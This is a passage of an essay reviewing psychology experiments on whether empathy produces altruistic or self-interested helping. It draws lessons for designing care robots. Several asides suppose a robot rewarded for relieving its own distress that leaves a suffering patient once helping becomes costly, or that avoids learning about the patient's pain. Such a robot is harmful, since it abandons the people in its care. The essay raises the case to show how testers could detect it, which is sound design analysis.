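The placebo experiment makes a ceiling effect in the helping rate less likely. When escape was difficult, only 58 percent of the concerned women helped, and the rate was no lower when escape was easy. But the figures can't rule out that the shocks seemed so mild that concerned women had far more motivation than they needed to help. An easy escape could then have reduced that motivation without changing their decisions. One way to test this is to make helping more unpleasant, as Batson's group did two years later.

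Observers could also have felt better by derogating Elaine, deciding that she was weak or somehow deserved her trouble. Those who couldn't leave had the most to gain from this. But 70 percent of the distressed women in this position took her shocks, which they would have had little reason to do if many of them had derogated her. Derogation may have mattered more among women who were free to leave, particularly when they had already seen from a questionnaire that Elaine was nothing like them. It explains the placebo experiment less well, because the researchers didn't vary how similar she seemed in that experiment.

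### Carol and the discussion group

*More Evidence That Empathy Is a Source of Altruistic Motivation* (Toi and Batson, 1982) replaced the shocks with a more ordinary need. Participants listened to a recorded interview with Carol, a student who had broken her legs in a car accident and fallen far behind. According to the encyclopedia article *Empathy altruism*, she might have had to drop out of college. Participants could help by going over lecture notes with her.

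Oster (1991), in *The Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help*, describes the procedure in detail. The experimenters told half the participants to imagine Carol's experience as they listened, and the other half to attend only to the facts. All participants then rated their feelings on 28 adjectives, some describing concern and others distress. In several such studies, Batson's group found that the imagining instructions led to higher concern ratings and the factual instructions to higher distress ratings.

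Participants with an easy escape believed they would never meet Carol. Those with a difficult escape believed she would be in their small psychology discussion group, where they would see her every week. People who had imagined her feelings helped at about the same rate in both cases. Those who had attended to the facts helped more when they expected to see her in class.

This was good support for the 1981 pattern, because it used a different need, a different kind of help and a different way of producing concern. But the escape was also different, since Elaine's observers could avoid the sight of someone in pain, while participants who never met Carol, whom they would not have seen in pain anyway, avoided a weekly reminder that they had refused to help. Poole (1991), in *Empathy as a Motivator of Prosocial Behaviour in Children*, explains that Batson's group thought of a difficult escape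 as one that would bring a lot of guilt and shame.

A person who helps Carol because they will see her next week may be avoiding embarrassment rather than relieving distress at her suffering. The Elaine experiments are a closer comparison for an agent with a self-relief reward, because they changed whether the observer would keep receiving the distressing signal, much as the corridor did for the robot.

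### When helping hurts

Batson, O'Quin and colleagues (1983) next ran three studies, reported in *Influence of Self-Reported Distress and Empathy on Egoistic Versus Altruistic Motivation to Help*, that grouped participants by the feelings they reported instead of manipulating those feelings. This avoided the deception of the pill and the questionnaire, but participants were no longer assigned to these groups at random. People who report a lot of concern may differ from others in many ways, for example by being more dutiful or more eager to seem kind.

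The familiar pattern appeared again in two of the studies. The textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong presents the data from one of them and concludes that concerned people mostly help whether or not they can easily escape, while people who feel mainly distress tend to help only when leaving wouldn't spare them that distress.

The remaining study made helping more painful. The researchers told participants that the shocks they would take over were at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". They expected that the wish to avoid real pain might override concern. The results supported this, as even people who reported considerable concern now helped less when escape was easy. This finding is an exception to Batson and Shaw's later summary that an easy exit reduces helping only among people who mainly feel distress.

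The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the result as easily compatible with altruism, since even an altruist may decline to help when helping is too great a burden. But the burden alone should have reduced helping whether or not people could leave. Instead, being able to leave began to affect whether people helped.

Batson and Shaw argue that a situation that arouses concern usually arouses self-interested motives as well, and that when one action serves several motives, their strengths should add up. Suppose an observer would accept 4 units of pain for the victim's sake and another 3 to end her own distress. She will accept up to 7 if she can't leave, but no more than 4 if she can leave easily, because leaving would also relieve her distress.

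She helps when the shocks are mild (3 units), whether or not she can leave, but when they are painful (6 units) she helps only if she can't leave. The table compares her with an observer who would accept 7 units only to relieve her own distress and another who would accept 4 only for the victim's sake.

| Observer's motive | Mild shocks, easy escape | Mild shocks, difficult escape | Painful shocks, easy escape | Painful shocks, difficult escape |
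|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own relief only | Leaves | Helps | Leaves | Helps |
| Victim's relief only | Helps | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both | Helps | Helps | Leaves | Helps |

An observer who cares about the victim and also wants relief from her own distress acts like an altruist when helping means taking mild shocks and like an egoist when the shocks are painful, though her motives are the same in both cases. If concerned people are like her, the 1981 experiments showed that their concern was enough by itself to make them accept mild shocks, but not that they had no wish for relief.

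Another possible reading is that the threat of pain draws people's attention to themselves and so weakens their concern for the other person. Oster describes the result roughly this way, as self-concern taking over. It is hard to tell the two readings apart from overall rates of helping, but both imply that an escape test for agents should vary how demanding it is to help. A care robot rewarded partly for the patient's recovery and partly for its own relief might stay and help in every test where helping was easy, even though it was free to leave, and then leave the first time that fetching a nurse took a lot of effort.

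### Leaving without blame

An observer who leaves no longer has to watch the suffering, but others may still blame her, or she may blame herself. Someone who doubts altruism can argue that feeling sorry for the sufferer makes this blame worse, so concerned people stay and help because leaving wouldn't spare them the guilt. Batson's group tested this by also giving people a way to avoid the blame.

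In one such experiment, by Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986), students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend, and could then volunteer to spend time with her. Some believed that both Janet and the experimenter would learn of a refusal. For others, the researchers kept answers private with sealed envelopes and an anonymous questionnaire, and promised that Janet would never know anyone had been asked to help. Students who had tried to imagine her feelings offered more time than those who had read the notes objectively, even when nobody would learn of a refusal. A companion study that measured concern instead of inducing it had a similar result.

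People can still feel guilty about not helping when nobody else knows, so in three studies published in 1988, Batson's group gave participants a good excuse for not helping. In one study, people deciding whether to pledge time to a young woman in need saw a form on which either five or two of the seven people asked before them had agreed. Those who felt little concern helped less often when most of the others had refused, while those who felt a lot of concern helped at a high rate either way.

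One of these excuses let people look helpful without helping. Participants could offer to take a peer's electric shocks, but had to pass a qualifying test first. Some heard that most students passed, and others heard that most failed. Anyone who mainly wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer, make little effort when the standard was hard, and fail without feeling guilty. Participants who felt little concern for the peer performed worse when the standard was hard, while those who felt a lot of concern performed better, as though they were trying harder to qualify for the shocks.

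This is some of the strongest evidence that concerned people wanted the other person's suffering to end, because the experiment measured effort rather than a promise. It still doesn't rule out that they helped to avoid some form of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that many participants may have believed in an all-knowing God who punishes people for not helping, and sealed envelopes would hide nothing from such a God.

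Oster raised a more ordinary alternative. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz uses the term "personal norm" for a person's sense of a moral obligation to do a particular thing. Breaking such a norm brings guilt and a loss of self-respect, and keeping it brings pride. Oster measured students' personal norms and then gave them a chance to help Carol, without trying to induce concern or distress. Students with strong norms helped at a high rate even when escape was easy, while those with weak norms did so only when escape was difficult.

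The pattern that Batson's group took as the sign of altruism can also appear when researchers group people by their sense of duty. Students with a strong sense of duty may also have felt more concern for Carol, which would make Oster's result less of a challenge to that interpretation than it seems.

### Other laboratories and children

Batson and his collaborators ran all six of the main escape experiments, so a detail of how they recruited students or presented the victim could have influenced every result. Results from elsewhere were less clear. Oster, at Michigan State University, first tried to reproduce the instructions from the Carol experiment with materials Batson supplied. Hearing about Carol aroused more concern and more distress than a recording of a student discussing her hobbies. But students told to imagine Carol's feelings didn't report significantly more concern than students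 told to attend to the facts, who reported only slightly more distress.

This failure is about the method used to produce concern, and Oster didn't test the effect of an exit in that study. Still, if the instructions don't reliably change what people feel, researchers who use them can't be sure which feeling they are testing.

Poole, at Simon Fraser University, used the escape conditions from the Carol experiment with 180 ten-year-old girls. The girls watched a video of another ten-year-old who needed help with her schoolwork, and said how much time they would give her. Half of them expected to meet her later. Poole measured each girl's empathy with this child and with the characters in seven other short films.

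The girls offered more help when they expected to see the child again. Those who empathized more with the characters in the seven films also offered more, but empathy with the child made no significant difference. Neither kind of empathy significantly changed the effect of having an easy way to leave, though for empathy with the film characters the averages were in the direction that Batson's hypothesis predicts.

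Poole's study had many more participants than either of the 1981 experiments, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than its size suggests because it measured something different. Poole scored empathy partly by how closely a girl's emotion matched that of the person on the screen. A girl who became upset because the child was upset would score highly, but on Batson's theory she might be feeling personal distress, which makes people leave. The study shows that an easy exit can still affect whether people who share another's feeling help, but it is a weaker test of whether the same is true of people who feel compassion.

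Poole also describes how Eisenberg, McCreath and Ahn (1988) tried to study the question without staging an emergency. They watched children at play and treated unrequested help as similar to helping when escape is easy, because a child who did nothing could carry on playing. Helping on request was more like helping when escape is difficult. Among five-year-olds, facial and bodily signs of empathy correlated moderately with spontaneous helping, and signs of personal distress correlated moderately with helping on request. The children's own reports of empathy were unrelated to either kind of helping.

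This fits Batson's theory, although researchers in a playroom have little control over how free each child feels to leave. Poole adds that the children felt empathy for someone unconnected with the child they later helped.

Children's words and faces don't always match, which is a good reason to measure feelings in other ways. In *Relation of Sympathy and Personal Distress to Prosocial Behavior*, Eisenberg, Fabes and colleagues (1989) recorded the heart rates and facial expressions of children and adults who saw people in need and could easily avoid helping them. Heart rate tends to slow when someone attends closely to the outside world and to rise with anxiety, so it can roughly distinguish concern from distress without self-reports. People whose heart rate slowed as they watched were more willing to help. Because everyone could avoid helping easily, the study can't show whether anxious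 people would have helped more if avoiding it had been difficult. But the result suggests that concern and distress differ in more than the words people choose from a list.

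## Whether leaving the scene also ends the feeling

An observer who left no longer saw Elaine being shocked, but she still knew the shocks were continuing. In 1991 the psychologists Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein suggested an objection to Batson's results based on this. An observer who feels strong concern may expect to keep feeling bad after she leaves, so she might help for purely selfish reasons even if she is free to go.

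The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of leaving your own mother in grave distress without helping her. Few people would expect to feel fine afterward. Batson's theory makes the problem worse. Batson and Shaw hold that concern for a person in need grows with the observer's attachment to them, and say that attachment brings heartache at separation. If so, the people who arouse the most concern are also the hardest to put out of mind, and an experiment that increases concern probably increases lingering distress too.

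The questionnaire in the 1981 similarity experiment may have had this effect. In earlier research by Krebs, people who watched someone similar to themselves suffer said they identified with him more, and they felt worse while waiting for the painful part to begin. Batson reads this as a sign of concern for the other person. But people who felt worse while watching may also have had more distress left after they went home.

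Observers who act only to relieve their own distress can produce the whole one-versus-three pattern, in which one group leaves and three help. Suppose that helping carries a penalty of 3, watching to the end carries 5, and leaving carries 0.5 plus whatever distress persists. If 10 percent of the distress persists in observers with little concern, their total penalty for leaving is 1, so they leave. If 80 percent persists in observers with a lot of concern, their penalty for leaving is 4.5, so they help. Observers who can't leave face a penalty of 5 for watching, so they help whether or not they feel concern.

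The objection also applies to the other 1981 experiment, which used a pill. Women who believed concern was their real reaction to Elaine may have expected to keep feeling it after the session. To separate the two explanations, an experiment had to change how long people expected the feeling to last.

### Making the victim easy to forget

In *Altruism or psychological escape*, Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) ran two experiments that separately varied how much empathic concern participants felt and how easily they expected to escape the victim's suffering psychologically.

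In the numerical example, the concerned observer helps only because 80 percent of her distress would persist if she left. If an experimenter convinces her that only 10 percent would persist, her penalty for leaving falls from 4.5 to 1, and she should leave like everyone else. An observer whose goal is to end the victim's suffering has no reason to change her mind, because the victim will suffer just as much whether or not anyone remembers it.

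In both experiments, participants who felt more concern helped more often, even when they expected psychological escape to be easy. Stocks and colleagues conclude that empathy produces a motive to reduce the victim's suffering rather than one's own unpleasant arousal. The Stanford Encyclopedia also says that the belief that thoughts of the victim will linger doesn't seem to play a significant role in why concerned people help, at least in situations like the ones Batson set up. Those situations involved students and strangers, so they don't tell us much about the case of the mother in distress, where people would ordinarily expect the thoughts to linger and where both motives may be strong.

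The experiments depended on what participants expected when they made their choice. According to the notes to a 2017 book on altruism (Atlantic Books), participants could still think about Katie, the person in need, after the test, but this doesn't affect the result. The manipulation probably also weakened guilt as a motive. Someone who expects to stop thinking about a victim presumably also expects to stop thinking about having refused to help her, an expectation that sealed envelopes could not create.

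The result doesn't rule out self-relief as a partial motive. Concerned people helped more than unconcerned people when forgetting seemed easy, but their helping may still have depended partly on what they expected to remember. Stocks and colleagues add that the first experiment suggests the wish for psychological escape is an important prosocial motive, separate from the one that empathy produces. If they are right, some people help partly so that they won't keep remembering the victim. This help still benefits the victim, but it should stop when the helper finds an easier way to forget.

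What people expect to feel later can also differ from what they feel while choosing. On Byrnes's account of Sympathy Reward, the thought of someone's suffering is unpleasant in itself. A participant who considers walking out has to think about the victim, and the plan "leave, and she goes on suffering" may feel bad at that moment even if the participant is sure of feeling fine in an hour. The plan to help may feel better. Telling participants that they will easily forget the victim wouldn't remove this kind of discomfort. But a participant who helps for this reason isn't obviously an egoist, because the discomfort may simply be how a desire for the victim's relief feels.

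### Sadness

In 1987, social psychologist Robert Cialdini and his group proposed that the negative-state relief hypothesis could explain Batson's results. According to this hypothesis, seeing someone suffer makes concerned people sad, and they help to improve their own mood. Sadness is more likely than alarm to last after someone leaves the scene, so the hypothesis can hold even if an easy exit doesn't reduce helping. It also implies that people would be less likely to help if something else cheered them up.

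Mark Schaller and Cialdini defended the sadness explanation in 1988, and Batson's group tested and rejected it in experiments published the following year. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues wrote that some psychologists doubted Batson had won every battle, but that his position in the wider argument "does appear to have won the war in important respects".

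According to Oster, Cialdini's group found in 1987 that helping correlated with a tendency to give socially desirable answers, but only among participants who had taken an empathic attitude toward the victim. This suggests that some of the concerned helpers wanted to look good, which is harder to reconcile with altruism. The experiment with Janet, the lonely student, is evidence against this motive, since students who imagined her feelings offered more help even in private.

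Philosophers have continued the argument about sadness on different grounds. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued that egoists could still explain Batson's data, for example with a modified version of negative-state relief. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, replied that the modified version isn't egoistic.

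May's argument concerns desires that involve both oneself and someone else. In one of his examples, Nate sees Brenda trapped under a car and wants, as an end in itself, to be the one who helps her. The desire is partly about Nate, but he can't satisfy it unless Brenda benefits, so May calls her an "essential beneficiary" and counts the desire as altruistic. By the same reasoning, an observer who wants to be cheered up by this victim's recovery, and by nothing else, can't satisfy that desire by watching a comedy or taking a walk, but only if the victim recovers.

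For an engineer, this distinction matters more than which label to use. If a robot could get relief only from the patient's actual recovery, it would have an other-state reward, even though the reward came through easing the robot's own distress. The problem with a self-relief reward is that the robot can earn it without the patient benefiting.

### Oneness with the victim

Cialdini and colleagues replaced sadness with a new explanation. They argued that the conditions that produce concern also make people see more of themselves in the other person, a feeling they called oneness. If people see part of themselves in the person they help, then helping is not selfless. An observer who felt oneness with Elaine also couldn't escape that feeling by leaving the room.

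They give two reasons to expect such a feeling. First, earlier studies had found that people who take another's perspective see more of themselves in that person, and that people in close relationships are slower to judge whether a trait is theirs when their partner doesn't share it. Second, helping relatives can spread one's own genes, but people can't perceive genes directly, so they have to rely on cues such as kinship, friendship, familiarity and similarity. Batson names these same cues as sources of attachment and therefore of concern.

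Ninety students took part in the first of their three studies. Each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much they would help from seven increasingly demanding options. The least demanding were doing nothing and giving the person an apartment guide, followed by options such as driving the person around for a few hours, up to having the person stay in their home. They also rated their concern, personal distress and sadness. To measure oneness, the researchers asked which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and how much the student would use the word "we" for the two of them.

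In all three studies, concern stopped predicting willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account. They concluded that concern affects helping mainly as an emotional signal of oneness.

This is weaker evidence than an escape experiment in some respects. The students said what they would do about an imagined eviction, and none of them had a chance to escape. Concern and oneness also both rise as a relationship gets closer, and when two causes rise together, a statistical analysis can attribute most of the effect to whichever one the researchers measured more precisely. Later in 1997, Batson's group identified several problems with the method and ran two experiments that avoided them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, concern clearly contributed to helping in both.

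The encyclopedia also questions what the circles measure. For the help to be egoistic, the helper must think that she and the other are literally one person, as a woman of 30 does when she saves money for herself at 70. Rating someone as very similar, or choosing circles that overlap, doesn't show that she thinks this. Batson and Shaw had doubted that people ever merge with others like this outside "some mystical states". Cialdini and colleagues don't claim that people confuse their bodies. They write that if one person stubs a toe, the other won't feel the same sharp pain, though he may wince in sympathy. But limiting the claim in this way also weakens the case for calling the resulting help selfish.

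The drive of Yoshida and Man's agent included its partner's drive, which gave it something like oneness without any puzzle about identity. But measures of oneness, such as a pair of overlapping circles or use of the word "we", would not show whether such an agent would still help once it could leave.

Cialdini and colleagues also criticize how Batson's group argued for altruism. The group ruled out escape from distress in one set of experiments, social disapproval in another, guilt in a third and sadness in a fourth. But different selfish motives may operate in different situations, so a motive that had no effect on people who read Janet's notes might still have motivated people who watched Elaine. Testing a robot for one way of escaping distress at a time would have the same problem. The robot in the worked example turned down its own distress when the door was locked, and a tester who had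 checked only the door would have missed this.

### A duty that follows people out

Oster's thesis suggests that something other than distress can stay with a person who leaves. He was testing Schwartz's theory that people act on their personal norms, or sense of moral obligation, unless they deny responsibility for what happens to the other person. Oster gave questionnaires on both traits to 552 students and recruited about a hundred with high or low scores. These students heard Carol's interview and then read a letter in which she asked for help with her notes.

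| Personal norms | Helped, easy escape | Helped, difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 of 22 (27%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Strong | 19 of 25 (76%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |

The clearest result in the table is the gap between students with weak and strong norms when escape was easy. The rise from 27 to 48 percent among students with weak norms is less certain, since groups this size could differ that much by chance.

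Students' tendency to deny responsibility made no reliable difference to whether they helped. Among those who tended not to deny it, 29 of 48 helped, compared with 26 of 52 among those who did. Oster suspected that the letter, together with one from Carol's professor, made it hard for anyone to see her problem as somebody else's.

Concern doesn't seem to explain the pattern for norms. Students with strong norms did report more concern after hearing Carol, but the pattern didn't change when Oster statistically removed the effect of reported concern. Concern was only weakly related to helping, with a correlation of 0.12 when escape was easy and 0.26 when it was difficult. On Batson's theory, the link should be stronger when escape is easy, because that is when people without concern leave. In a sample this small, the two correlations are too close to be much evidence against his theory, but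 they don't support it either.

In this experiment, a student with an easy escape could expect never to meet Carol, but she would still have to live with her own standards. Those standards could lead her to help even when escape was easy and she felt no distress about Carol. Oster's study can't establish whether the students wanted to do their duty for its own sake or to avoid feeling bad about neglecting it.

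### What the experiments leave open

Batson considers the matter closed, writing "Our search was over" because he saw no plausible egoistic explanation left. In the chapter *Premature Release of the Prime* of his book on the search for altruism, he explains that the possibility of lingering concern led him back to the first egoistic hypothesis he had tested. He cites research suggesting that physical escape did bring psychological escape in the original experiments, and then the two experiments by Stocks.

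The Stanford Encyclopedia is more cautious, judging that the evidence as a whole is not conclusive. It considers the altruistic explanation better than aversive-arousal reduction in situations like those that Batson and Stocks studied, and calls their work on the question a major advance. But Batson argues by eliminating egoistic explanations, and nobody has systematically tested one of them, the fear of God's punishment.

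People who fear that God will punish them for not helping may think punishment is more likely when the victim arouses their empathy. They would then help at a high rate when they felt concern, whether or not they could leave, so the escape experiments can't distinguish them from altruists. Expecting to forget the victim wouldn't change their behavior either, because they would expect God to remember. Researchers could first compare believers with nonbelievers, though the two groups might differ in other ways that affect helping.

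Egoism could also be false without altruism being true. Batson found no clear evidence for or against people upholding moral principles as an end in itself. According to the encyclopedia, he would have to rule out far more than principles of justice, because people may have an ultimate desire to follow any of countless norms they learn from their culture. Oster's result is a small reason to take this possibility seriously. Some helping may not come from ultimate desires at all. Besides learned habits, people may have inborn responses that natural selection favored because they worked in the past, and may carry them out without any goal in mind.

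Small samples are another concern, which a large study by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) only partly addresses. They registered their plans in advance, tested 680 people online, and described the findings as "unambiguously supportive" of a link between empathy and helping. This makes it less likely that the basic link was a chance result from a few dozen students in Kansas. But it doesn't show whether being able to leave weakens the link. People should help more when they feel more empathy, whether they help to relieve their own distress or for the other person's sake.

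### Persistence in a designed agent

A designer can build a robot without fear of a god or concern for its reputation, but Hoffman and Hornstein's objection still applies. If the robot's distress persists after it leaves the patient's room, it may go back or fetch a nurse every time to relieve it, and an observer could easily conclude that the robot was acting for the patient's sake.

Human observers act on how they expect to feel, and their expectations can be wrong. A student may help because she is sure that the memory of the victim's face will upset her for weeks, and never find out that the distress would have faded within hours. If a robot that keeps learning leaves a few times and the distress it predicted doesn't follow, the prediction should weaken, and so should the helping that depended on it.

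Distress that fades also limits how much the robot will do. Take the earlier example again, with a penalty of 3 for helping and 0.5 for leaving, and suppose the robot's distress of 0.5 per step shrinks to 80 percent of its previous value at each step after it leaves. The distress still to come is

0.4 + 0.32 + 0.256 + …

which never adds up to more than 2. Leaving therefore has a total penalty of at most 2.5, and the robot leaves. It would leave a patient who was going to suffer for a thousand steps, because its own distress ends long before his does. For an agent with an other-state reward and the same weight, leaving that patient would carry a penalty of 500.5.

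If the distress keeps 90 percent of its value at each step, it can add up to 4.5, and the penalty for leaving can reach 5. When the penalty for helping is 3, the robot now helps a patient with a long illness, just as the other-state agent does. If that penalty rises to 6, the robot won't help however long the patient would suffer, while the other-state agent still helps a patient who would otherwise suffer for a thousand steps. This difference would not appear in tests where helping is easy.

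Distress that never faded would remove this limit, but if it depended only on what the robot had once seen, it would continue even after someone else had helped the patient. The robot might then have to return to the room to learn that he was well. To function like concern for the patient, the distress would have to last exactly as long as his need.

Stocks and colleagues could only lead people to expect that their distress would end, but a tester can also end a robot's distress directly. She can clear it whenever the robot leaves the room while the patient still needs help, and let the robot go on learning. If it gradually stops fetching the nurse, it had kept helping because its distress would otherwise have lingered after it left.

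## Experiments in which people avoid, dull or reinterpret another's suffering

In the escape experiments, people could leave only after they had watched Elaine receive shocks or listened to Carol's interview. Outside the laboratory, people can often turn away sooner, for example by crossing the street when they see a homeless man ahead.

In his review *Empathy* (2014), the psychologist Jamil Zaki sorts such behavior into three strategies: choosing which situations to enter, where to direct attention, and how to judge what one sees. These roughly match avoiding, muting and reinterpreting, and cover most of the ways Byrnes thinks sympathy can fail. Zaki stresses that people can use any of them before or after a feeling arises, so a person who seems untroubled may have prevented the feeling rather than calmed it.

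### Choosing not to hear the appeal

In *Empathy Avoidance*, Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994) let participants choose between two versions of a homeless man's appeal for help, only one of which aimed to arouse empathy. Some participants knew they would soon have a chance to help him and that helping would demand a lot. Others expected an easy way to help, and the rest didn't know they would be asked to help. Those who expected the demanding request chose the empathy-arousing version less often than the other two groups did.

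People seem to have avoided the moving version because they foresaw that empathy would make them want to help. If they had avoided it only because sad stories are unpleasant, the burden of helping shouldn't have affected their choice, since the story was equally sad for everyone.

Their avoidance doesn't show whether the help would have been selfish. Suppose the moving version would cause a listener distress with a penalty of 5 unless she helped. If helping carries a penalty of 0.5, she can hear the appeal and help with little loss. If helping carries a penalty of 4, she will lose at least 4 by hearing the appeal, so a listener who cares only about her own relief should choose the other version. But someone who expects to start caring about the man if she hears it, and doesn't yet want to give up her time for him, would make the same choice. An agent with an other-state reward would not have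 this reason to avoid the moving version, because the man needs help whichever recording it hears.

Zaki describes similar behavior outside the laboratory. In a 1988 experiment, Mark Pancer put an unattended table with a charity appeal in a busy university walkway. Passers-by kept farther away when the appeal showed a suffering child than when it showed a healthy one. Another study found that people prone to personal distress were less willing to volunteer for work that would expose them to suffering, such as helping disfigured patients. In a third, some households were warned before a fundraiser came to the door, which led more people to avoid the visit and reduced donations.

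Pancer's result is the closest of these to the robot that learns which corridor leads to moaning, because the conditions differed only in what people would see. The households may have been avoiding an awkward refusal at the door rather than anyone's suffering.

### The empathy selection task

People may also avoid empathy when nobody will ask them for anything. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) had adults recruited online choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. After each choice, the participant saw a photograph of a person, who in the first studies was a child refugee. The objective deck required writing a sentence about the child's age and gender. The empathy deck required trying to feel what the child was feeling and writing a sentence about that. In nearly all the studies, participants had to wait ten seconds before submitting an answer from either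 deck, so the objective deck was not simply a way to finish early.

Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose empathy about 36 percent of the time. The odds of choosing it fell by about 2 percent with each choice, which would more than halve them over the 40 choices in a typical session.

The researchers changed the task several times to find out what people were avoiding:

| Empathy option | Alternative | Share choosing empathy |
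|---|---|---|
| Feel what a child refugee feels | Describe the child's age and gender | 33% and 26% in two studies |
| Share an angry person's feelings and name them | Name the emotion on the person's face | 41% |
| Feel what an angry or sad person feels | Stay detached | 41%, 35% and 37% in three studies |
| Feel what a happy person feels | Stay detached | 34%, 34% and 38% in the same three studies |
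| Empathize with a child refugee for 10 seconds | Empathize for 3 seconds | 38% |

The results for happy faces are hard to explain by vicarious distress, because sharing a stranger's happiness shouldn't be distressing. Participants rated empathy as more effortful and more unpleasant than the alternative, and thought they were worse at it. This last belief was most closely linked to avoiding empathy. In two further studies, participants received false feedback after some practice. Those told they were only average at empathy chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, while those told they were better at it than 95 percent of people chose it 48 and 51 percent of the time, so they no longer avoided it.

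A modest extra payment was enough to offset this reluctance. In hypothetical choices between different payments for the two decks, participants valued $2 for an empathy trial about as much as $1.61 for an objective one.

The task is therefore weak evidence that people look away to relieve distress, but it suggests another reason an agent might look away. Working out what someone else feels takes effort, and an agent may stop trying if the effort brings no reward. A robot would have the same incentive if its designer penalized it for the computation it used to model the patient. If it stopped modeling the patient, it would miss the patient's pain without ever having been distressed by it.

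The task also differs from seeing someone in pain, because participants had to try to feel something for a stranger in a photograph, whereas the women who watched Elaine probably became upset without trying. Participants' feelings also couldn't help the people in the photographs, which may have made the effort seem pointless. In one supplementary study, people read short descriptions of good and bad events in someone's life and preferred empathy to detachment. They also thought they were better at empathy, which fits the explanation based on effort and skill.

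Cameron and colleagues found that people who more often chose to empathize for ten seconds instead of three said they would give more to a children's charity, with a correlation of 0.32. But the donation was hypothetical, and the correlation may arise because generous people are more willing both to empathize for longer and to give.

The decks mainly tested whether people would share another's feelings, not whether they would feel compassion. *Caring is Costly* reports that people also avoided compassion, and found it more mentally taxing than either empathy or detachment. They avoided it less when the other person was close to them. When the researchers used more detailed and immersive pleas for help, participants still preferred to escape feeling compassion, but not significantly more than they preferred to escape watching with detachment. Participants in that study may have wanted to avoid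 the plea itself, regardless of what they were asked to feel.

### Refusing to find out

People can also avoid information about how their own choices affect others. A participant might choose between $6 and $5 for herself, and be able to find out for free which option is better for a stranger. If she doesn't look, she can take the $6 without knowing whether she has hurt anyone. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined the results of such experiments in *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants.

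The meta-analysis "Ignorance by Choice" found that 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters provided the information. If the participants who looked chose as they would have when given the information, the whole drop came from the 40 percent who didn't look. Their rate of altruistic choices must then have been about 39 points lower than it would have been with the information. This rough estimate suggests that many of them would have chosen altruistically if they had been given the information.

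Vu and colleagues think that ignorance gives people an excuse to be selfish and still think well of themselves, and their evidence is consistent with this. That motive has little to do with relieving distress, and a robot with no opinion of itself wouldn't share it. But a robot whose distress depends on its beliefs could also benefit from staying ignorant. Once it knew that the patient was in pain, leaving wouldn't end its distress, so it would have a strong reason not to find out.

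### Feeling less for eight children than for one

Muting is harder to study than avoidance because the observer still sees the suffering, so researchers have to infer whether she has dulled her feelings. Muting may help explain why people tend to feel no more for many victims than for one, and sometimes less. A common explanation is that emotions respond to individuals, not numbers. *Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) proposed instead that people expect the needs of a large group to be overwhelming or expensive, and hold their feelings down in advance.

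In the first experiment, 120 students saw photographs of either one child or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. Half the students expected to be asked how much they would donate. The other half felt more compassion for eight children than for one, while those expecting the question felt, if anything, slightly less for eight than for one. Expecting the question reduced compassion for eight children but made no clear difference to compassion for one.

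In the second experiment, sixty students looked at one, four or eight children for a minute and continually moved a slider to show how upset they were. All of them expected to be asked for a donation. Only students who were good at managing their emotions, according to a questionnaire, felt less upset about larger groups, and they differed reliably from the other students after about 30 seconds. These students' distress over the larger groups stayed fairly low throughout, rather than rising and then falling as it would have if they had become upset and then calmed down.

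In their third experiment, Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. Distress over one child grew during the minute in both groups, but distress over eight children grew only among the students told to let themselves feel.

These three experiments are reasonable evidence that people can keep themselves from feeling vicarious distress, and that they are more likely to do so when feeling it might cost them money. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the groups were small and several of the main results were only just statistically significant. In the third experiment, students who saw eight children didn't feel significantly less when told to stay detached than when told to feel. All three experiments measured feelings rather than donations, so they can't show whether students who muted their distress gave less.

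### Placebo painkillers

Researchers can dull vicarious distress more directly by giving people an inactive pill that they believe is a painkiller. Such a pill can reduce a person's own pain, and in 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues at the University of Vienna reported that it also reduced empathy for someone else's. This would be expected if people register the pain of others partly through their own pain system.

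Later studies had mixed results. In *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) scanned people as they looked at pictures of others in pain. The participants had responded to a placebo in an earlier session. The placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, a brain region that processes bodily sensations. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) found no reduction in empathy that was specific to bodily sensation.

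Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, tested whether a placebo painkiller affects how much people help. In a preregistered study, 45 adults who had the placebo and 45 whose sensitivity to pain was unchanged could make a physical effort to reduce another person's pain. The placebo group chose to help less often at the lowest level of help on offer, and made less effort when they did help.

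The placebo therefore reduced helping in some respects, but it isn't clear that it reduced vicarious distress. The study didn't reproduce the earlier finding that people who take a placebo painkiller feel less empathy than others. Across all participants, those who found the other person's pain more unpleasant helped more, and a statistical analysis traced the placebo's effect on helping to this unpleasantness. That explanation would be more convincing if the two groups had clearly differed in empathy. The placebo may have affected effort in some other way, for example by making people feel relaxed.

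Even a clear result would not show why people help. People who help to relieve their own distress should help less when the pill reduces that distress. But if the pill also dulls concern, people who help out of concern should help less too.

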